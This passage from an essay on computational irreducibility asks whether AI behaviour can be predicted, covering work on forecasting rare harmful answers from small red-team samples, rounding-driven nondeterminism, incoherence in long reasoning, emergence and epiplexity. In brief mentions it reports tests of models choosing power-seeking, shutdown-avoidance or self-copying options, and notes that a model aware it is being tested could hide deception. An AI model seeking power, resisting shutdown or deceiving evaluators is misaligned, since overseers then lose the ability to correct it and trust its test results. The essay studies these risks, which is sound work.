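Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. If p is the chance for the riskiest request, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

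For the main experiment, a language model generated 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 86% when the team used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

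A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts were off by much more. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The method, which fitted a curve to only the riskiest few requests, underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, underestimated it 72% of the time.

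Jones and colleagues also tested non-hostile use. They generated 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the harmful option were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 in the cases where forecasts matter most, when the harmful option had never been the more likely one during testing. The team acknowledges that a model's choice on a questionnaire may not match what it does as an agent.

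Many low-risk requests can add up to a high total risk. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. The team also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten when it started from 1,000 requests.

The work the method saves depends on how one measures p. The main experiment measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass per request, so a forecast from 900 requests to 90,000 avoids 99% of the work. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, so in a smaller experiment the team sampled 100 or 500 answers to each request. At 100 answers each, testing 1,000 requests takes as many runs as trying 100,000 requests once. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping the sampling early for requests that look safe.

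The forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The team did not test what happens when future requests differ. It also did not test forecasts for billions of requests, because checking them would cost too much.

These experiments contradict Park's fourth step for questions of this kind, since a small test can give a rough forecast of a much larger deployment. They don't contradict his fifth step, because the forecasts are coarse and nobody has shown that they hold for unfamiliar requests.

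### Identical prompts, different answers

Running the model on a prompt doesn't always predict its next answer to that prompt either. Much of the variation comes from deliberate random sampling. Greedy decoding removes that randomness, but the same prompt still often produces different text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that even fixing the random seed and processing one request at a time doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

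The cause is rounding. Suppose a processor keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits but still round. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that they add many numbers in parallel, and that the order can depend on how they schedule the work and how many requests they process together. Other people's requests can therefore affect the result.

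These differences are tiny and usually don't change the text. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can reverse their ranking. The model then writes a different token, and everything after it can change, just as a draft model's text diverges from a large model's after the first mismatch.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models with greedy decoding in 12 settings that differed in processor type, processor count and the number of requests handled at once. Accuracy and answer length varied between settings, and accuracy varied more for models that reason at length. When the processors used 32 bits per number instead of 16, the variation almost disappeared, but the weights needed twice as much memory.

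This unpredictability is unrelated to irreducibility, because someone who repeated every operation in the same order would get exactly the same text. Still, a copy of the model on another machine may predict the exact wording imperfectly, even though it does all the same work.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

If a model makes the same mistake every time, one earlier run is enough to predict it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this is the case. They split a model's error into two parts, bias (the error of its average behaviour) and variance (how far single runs differ from that average), so that

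error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence. For example, two agents might each write a program that has to pass tests A and B. The first agent's program always passes A and always fails B, while the second agent's program passes each test half the time. Both agents fail half the tests on average, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second an incoherence of 0.5. After watching one run, an observer can predict every later result of the first agent but can only guess those of the second.

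The team sampled at least 30 runs per question from several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tests covered science questions, safety questions and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes reported faults in real software. In every case, incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

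Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues split the runs for each question at their median length. On both the science questions and SWE-bench, the longer runs were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, although their average accuracy was similar. Comparing runs on the same question controls for its difficulty, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the incoherence. A run may become long because the model has reached a point where several continuations are about equally likely. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, and combining several answers also reduced it.

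In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion weights, larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise even while a model makes fewer mistakes overall.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, Barnes's method of predicting behaviour from goals would work less well for those failures. A developer could still estimate how often an agent fails by running it many times, even without being able to predict individual failures.

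SWE-bench makes such repetition easy because researchers can restore the same software and start again. They can't return the open internet, or the people an agent deals with, to an earlier state. Developers can test agents in substitute environments before release, but as Jenner pointed out to Park, such a test can miss deception if the model can tell it is being tested, so the testers would first have to convince the model that it isn't.

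## Is predictability a matter of degree?

Park's argument depends on a yes-or-no answer to whether AI agents are irreducible. Some systems are easier to predict than others, and Richard Ngo replied that irreducibility hides more than it clarifies because it treats this continuous property as binary.

Ngo also noticed that Park sometimes wanted predictions that are likely to hold in a new environment, and sometimes predictions that are guaranteed to. Ngo wrote that almost everyone agrees researchers are unlikely to get such guarantees for AI. But no science except fundamental physics has them. The others rely on coarse-grained models, which work poorly in new conditions in fields such as ecology and fairly well in fields such as chemistry. Neural networks are very complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are very easy to repeat, as in chemistry. Ngo didn't think anyone could tell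 in advance which comparison would turn out better, because that depends on future breakthroughs.

His point about guarantees is hard to dispute, but a continuous property may not make a binary one useless. Temperature is continuous, yet it still matters whether water is above or below freezing.

### What each version of irreducibility rules out

Tabatabaei Ghomi makes a more detailed case against the binary view. He considers several precise definitions of irreducibility and asks what would be impossible to predict under each.

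One version relies on the halting problem, which rules out only a single method that works in every case.

In another version, which Tabatabaei Ghomi attributes to Rudy Rucker, a process is irreducible if no formula gives its result. The bacteria example refutes this, because doubling the population generation by generation is a shortcut but not a formula.

Zwirn and Delahaye's version compares how the work grows with the number of steps, n, which reliably shows which method is faster only when n is large. For example, a wasteful doubling program might perform 100 operations per generation. For nine generations it needs 900 operations, while counting every division takes only 511. From the tenth generation on, the wasteful program is faster, and its lead grows rapidly. Before that, the method with the worse growth rate can be used to predict the result of the better one.

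Finally, some researchers call a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a number of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10^62 centuries to do this for 100 towns. But the estimate applies only to exact solutions, and fast methods can find routes that are nearly as short. Exact solutions are also often easier to find than this, and programs that rule out most routes without trying them have found them for tens of thousands of towns.

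Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only when it must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. This is mostly right, but two steps in his argument are weaker than they look. First, a predictor can easily outpace the wasteful program because that program is badly written. If a process runs efficiently and is irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, a predictor can cut the running time by only a constant factor. Second, accepting an approximate answer does not always make an NP-hard problem easy. Some versions of circuit discovery in neural networks remain intractable even then.

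### Grading a forecast

Scientific predictions are never perfect, so forecasters grade them. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, one takes the probability the forecaster gave it, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, averaged over all forecasts. If it rains after a forecast of 60% rain and 40% no rain, the score for that day is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32.

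A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. Suppose two forecasters each favour the right outcome on six of ten rainy days. The one who always claims to be 60% sure scores 0.48, and the one who always claims to be 90% sure scores 0.66. The overconfident forecaster does worse than someone who knows nothing about the weather and says 50% every day, who would score 0.5.

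The Brier score grades accuracy and confidence. It doesn't include the amount of computation behind a forecast, which is what irreducibility is about.

### The dispute about emergence

Tabatabaei Ghomi mainly argues against a theory of emergence. A property of a system is emergent if it seems new and unpredictable even to someone who knows all about the parts. According to theories of strong emergence, such properties, which may include conscious experience, are different in nature from the parts. According to theories of weak emergence, they result entirely from how the parts work, and surprise people only because nobody understands the system well enough. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim expected such surprises to disappear as science advanced, but much of biology and economics still can't be derived from physics.

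In 1997 Mark Bedau called a property weakly emergent if the only way to derive it is to simulate how the system's parts interact. The position of an ideal pendulum is not weakly emergent, because the formula x = A cos(ωt) gives it for any time t, where A is the size of the swing and ω sets its speed. To find the position of a ball in a pinball machine, one has to follow every bounce. A future mathematician might find a formula for pinball too, so Bedau appeals to irreducibility to rule this out for every possible observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* explains that the idea suits complexity science because it connects physical systems with the simulations researchers use to study them. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) also connects emergence with irreducibility.

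Tabatabaei Ghomi poses a dilemma for Bedau's definition of emergence. If a property is emergent whenever nobody can predict it perfectly without simulation, everything is emergent, because nobody can predict any physical system perfectly. If it is emergent only when nobody can predict it reasonably well, irreducibility no longer guarantees that anything is emergent. What counts as "reasonably well" would also depend on the observer's purposes, but Bedau wanted an observer-independent definition.

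Bedau could reply that predictions fail for different reasons. Forecasts of a real pendulum are imperfect because of measurement errors and small disturbances, and more computation wouldn't help. For an irreducible process, the obstacle is the computation itself. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that a similar proposal draws a purely theoretical line, which nobody could observe in practice. But the amount of work differs observably. The formula for the pendulum takes about as much work for the billionth swing as for the first, while the work for an irreducible process keeps growing. However, this reply requires a proof of irreducibility, and nobody has one for pinball or any other natural system.

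Philippe Huneman's version of the theory offers a more promising answer. He requires an emergent system to be unpredictable in detail but to show stable regularities at a higher level, as some cellular automata do after coarse-graining. One could then grade emergence by how much coarse-graining a system needs before it becomes predictable. Tabatabaei Ghomi considers this a step in the right direction, but thinks it may be impossible to formalise. One difficulty is that Rule 110 becomes perfectly predictable if the coarse-graining records only a block of cells that never reappears, so the grade would also have to reflect what the coarse-graining leaves out.

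In 2008 Paul Hovda tried to measure emergence by the amount of computation needed to derive a property. He conceded that the result depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step. This dependence makes exact figures arbitrary, but it matters less for large differences. A different way of counting might turn 1,000 steps into 10,000, but it won't close the gap between using Rule 90's formula and simulating a million steps.

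### Choosing the level of description

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises, is more optimistic about coarse-graining. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, he argues that irreducibility is not absolute and reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. His main examples are sudden transitions, such as market crashes and ecosystem collapses. As a system approaches a transition, it recovers more slowly from shocks, its fluctuations grow and its parts become more strongly correlated. These signs indicate that a transition is approaching, but not exactly when it will happen.

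This is a good example of getting a useful prediction by trying to predict less. The evidence for how well it works is less convincing. Sornette cites his group's warnings before the peak in US house prices in 2006 and before large falls in the Chinese stock market, but a fair assessment would also count any false alarms, and the essay doesn't.

The right variables may not exist for some systems. Nobody has found a coarse-graining of Rule 30, for example.

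### What a proof of impossibility adds

Suppose the best known way to predict a system takes a tenth of the work of running it. A more efficient method might still exist, and only a proved lower bound could rule that out.

Computer scientists have such a bound for sorting. There are 1,000! possible orders for 1,000 items, and no comparison between two items is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders that remain. Any method that relies on comparisons therefore needs at least 8,530 of them in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977, so no other comparison-based method can reduce this worst case by more than 5%.

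The theorems about Rule 110 are useful in the same way. They show that no formula as fast as Rule 90's can work for every starting row, so researchers can concentrate on particular starting rows, summaries or smaller speedups. There is no such theorem for Rule 30, so nobody knows which searches would fail.

Some impossibility proofs also rule out approximate predictions. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) proves such a result about pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string of 0s and 1s that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers generally believe that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

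Fortnow treats a trained model as an efficient way of computing a probability for every possible string, and assumes that it never gives any string a probability extremely close to zero. Fortnow proves that if such a model predicts the generator's strings at least as well as treating them as coin tosses would, its probabilities must be almost exactly those of coin tosses.

The proof uses the gap between the log probability that the model assigns to a string and the string's log probability under coin tosses. If the model's probabilities differed noticeably from those of coin tosses, the average gap would be different for the generator's strings than for real coin tosses. Calculating the gap would then be an efficient way to tell the two apart, and the proof assumes that no efficient way exists.

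Accepting less accurate predictions doesn't help here, since no efficient predictor can do noticeably better than guessing. However, the theorem applies to someone who doesn't know the seed. Anyone who has the seed can quickly run the generator, so the theorem doesn't prove irreducibility, which concerns people who know both the rule and the starting state. It does show that limits on computation can rule out approximate prediction as well as perfect prediction.

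Fortnow concludes from the same framework that a model can handle processes far too complicated for it to compute exactly, because it can give probabilities instead of a single definite answer.

### Work saved at a fixed error

The most direct way to measure the degree of predictability is to fix a question and an acceptable error, then compare the computation used by the most efficient known predictor with the computation needed to run the system. The result is usually a curve, because predictors can use less computation when a larger error is acceptable. For example, shorter proofs of a network's accuracy give looser bounds.

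This measure depends on the baseline and the unit of work. In the bacteria example, doubling takes far less work than counting every division but more than repeated squaring. Speculative decoding reduces the number of consecutive passes through a large language model but increases the total arithmetic.

The measure also leaves out the work of finding the predictor. A draft model takes little compute to run, but it first has to be trained. And because the measure is based on the known predictor that needs the least compute, discovering a more efficient one can change a system's score.

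### The prediction horizon

For chaotic systems, scientists often measure how far ahead a forecast remains good. Suppose the forecaster's initial error is δ and errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent. After time T the error is δe^(λT). The forecast stops being useful when this reaches the largest acceptable error, Δ, so the horizon is

T = ln(Δ/δ)/λ.

For λ = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, an initial error of 10^−6 gives a horizon of 11.5. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold, to 10^−9, lengthens the horizon only to 18.4. Because the initial error and the tolerance have such a weak effect, *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* concludes that the horizon depends mainly on λ.

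*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) mentions a convention that meaningful forecasts last at most two or three times 1/λ. This is much shorter than 11.5, and it agrees with the formula only if the initial error is between about a seventh and a twentieth of the tolerance. The paper also lists the simulation algorithm and arithmetic precision among the factors that affect the horizon, so the horizon doesn't depend on the system alone.

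According to *Predictability*, the formula is too naive for realistic systems. λ is a long-run average growth rate, so errors may grow faster or slower for a while. It also describes infinitely small errors, and larger ones may grow at a very different rate. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* therefore replaces λ with a growth rate that depends on the size of the error.

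This can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose errors in system A grow at a rate of 10 until they reach 0.001, and at a rate of 0.1 after that. A fluid might behave like this if its small eddies are highly chaotic but its large currents are fairly steady. In system B, errors always grow at a rate of 1. With an initial error of 10^−6 and a tolerance of 0.001, the horizon is 0.7 for A and 6.9 for B. With a tolerance of 0.1, it is 46.7 for A and 11.5 for B.

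The horizon measures how long knowledge of the starting state remains useful, not how much computation a forecast takes. The chaotic rule 4x(1 − x) has a short horizon even though an exact formula gives its later values. Rule 30 has an unlimited horizon because its starting row is known exactly, however much computation its later rows take.

### Information that a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) takes the observer's computing power into account. It starts from Claude Shannon's theory, in which X contains information about Y if knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. For Shannon's observer, who can compute anything, an encrypted message reveals as much about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text does, though most people couldn't use the encrypted version.

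Xu and colleagues instead allow the observer only a certain family of predictive models, V. They score each model by its average loss, −log p, as developers do with language models. The lowest loss that any model in V can reach is the observer's remaining uncertainty. This is H_V(Y|X) if the models can see X and H_V(Y|∅) if they can't. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

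In Rule 90, for example, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Suppose the neighbours' colours are random, and V contains only models that give each neighbour a weight, add up the weights of the black ones and turn the total into a probability. None of these models can do better than guessing, so the neighbours provide zero bits of usable information. If V also contains a model that can check whether the neighbours differ, they provide one full bit. An observer limited to the original models can get this bit too if someone else tells it whether the neighbours differ. Computation can therefore create usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory no processing of X can increase the information it provides about Y.

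Usable information can also depend on the direction of prediction. An ordinary computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but it has no known fast way to recover them from their product.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains that researchers can estimate usable information by training only two models, one that sees the input and one that doesn't, and taking the difference between their losses. Xu and colleagues proved that such estimates are reliable if there is enough data and the model family isn't too flexible. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that because the estimates are in bits, researchers can make many kinds of comparisons on one scale.

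The measure shows how much better an observer can predict Y with X than without it, but not how much computation the prediction takes. One family of predictors might need a thousand times more computation than another to provide the same bit of information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the definition limits only the finished predictor, so finding the best model in the family might take unlimited data and training.

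### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues put a single limit, T, on all the observer's computation, including training. Among the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within this limit, they look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity, and the average number of bits still needed given that program its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much computation can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

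Time-bounded entropy can be much higher than Shannon entropy. If a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. But for an efficient observer without the seed, the output has close to a million bits of time-bounded entropy and close to zero epiplexity.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large only if the network keeps learning for a long time. A more rigorous method typically gives values several times smaller, though the two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order.

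In one experiment, language models had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells, initially coloured at random, after 48 steps of an elementary cellular automaton.

| Automaton | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Low | Low |
| Rule 30 | Highest | Low |
| Rule 54 | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so after 48 steps the original pattern reappears 48 places to the right. The models learned this quickly but made no progress on Rule 30. Rule 54 produces small structures that travel and collide, as Rule 110 does, and the models kept getting better at predicting it. Rule 30 is the hardest of the three by time-bounded entropy, but its epiplexity is close to that of the trivial Rule 15.

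Predictability also depends on the number of steps and the direction. In a separate test over 8 steps, a transformer predicted Rule 30's later row as well as possible, but it never reached the best possible loss when predicting the starting row from the later one. In another test, over 4 steps, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the 32 starting cells. The models could still learn to predict as well as the visible cells allowed, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

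More computation can also make a system look simpler. For Rule 54, with a small compute budget, models that predicted the final row directly did better than models that could write out the rows in between. The epiplexity of direct prediction at first rose with the budget, apparently because the models learned to recognise more structures and collisions. Above a certain budget, writing out every step became the better method and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the models had learned the short rule itself.

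Finzi and colleagues use this effect to define emergence. Two observers with different computational budgets find the same amount of structure in a single step of a system, but over many steps the one with less computation has to learn more and more structure beyond what the other learns. This comes close to the formal, graded notion of emergence that Tabatabaei Ghomi thought might be impossible. But it depends on the observers' budgets, so it isn't the observer-independent property Bedau wanted. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that any particular system meets the definition, and their evidence comes from the experiment with Rule 54.

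Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure it measures is relevant to a particular question. Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the observer has the simulator's code, but irreducibility concerns observers who already have the code.

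Even a short and fast predictor may be impossible to find by training. Fortnow gives the example of a model that has to decrypt messages. This is easy if its weights contain the key, but a training method that could find those weights from examples alone would have broken the cipher.

### Why one scale is not enough

Predictability doesn't fit on a single scale, because which of two systems is easier to predict can depend on what is being predicted. Rule 154 is easier than Rule 110 when the task is to find exact cell colours starting from a single black cell. But a summary of how a random row evolves is easier to get for Rule 110, because it has known coarse-grainings and Rule 154 does not.

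The same is true of Ngo's two sciences. Chemistry is more predictable than ecology on the whole, but biologists can explain with a simple argument why most species have about as many males as females. Chemists, meanwhile, can't predict which carbon dioxide molecule in a glass of water will react next. As Tabatabaei Ghomi points out, the reaction happens only if the molecules collide at the right angle and with enough energy.

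One could average predictability over many questions, but somebody has to choose and weight the questions. A language model might be highly predictable on everyday requests but unpredictable when attackers try to provoke dangerous answers. Its average score would then depend mostly on the mix of requests.

Some systems are at least as predictable as others whatever the question. For example, Rule 0 turns every cell white after one step, so no question about its later rows is harder to answer than the same question about Rule 30. For most pairs of systems, which one is more predictable depends on the question, the acceptable error, the observer's knowledge and the computation available, so a statement about predictability is incomplete without them.

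Ngo was therefore right that predictability comes in degrees, but it isn't a single continuous property like temperature. Once someone has specified all these conditions, a process is either predictable or not, depending on whether any predictor meets them. A process is irreducible if it is unpredictable under one demanding set of conditions, in which the observer knows the rule and the starting state, wants the exact result after any number of steps, and has much less computation available than running the process takes.
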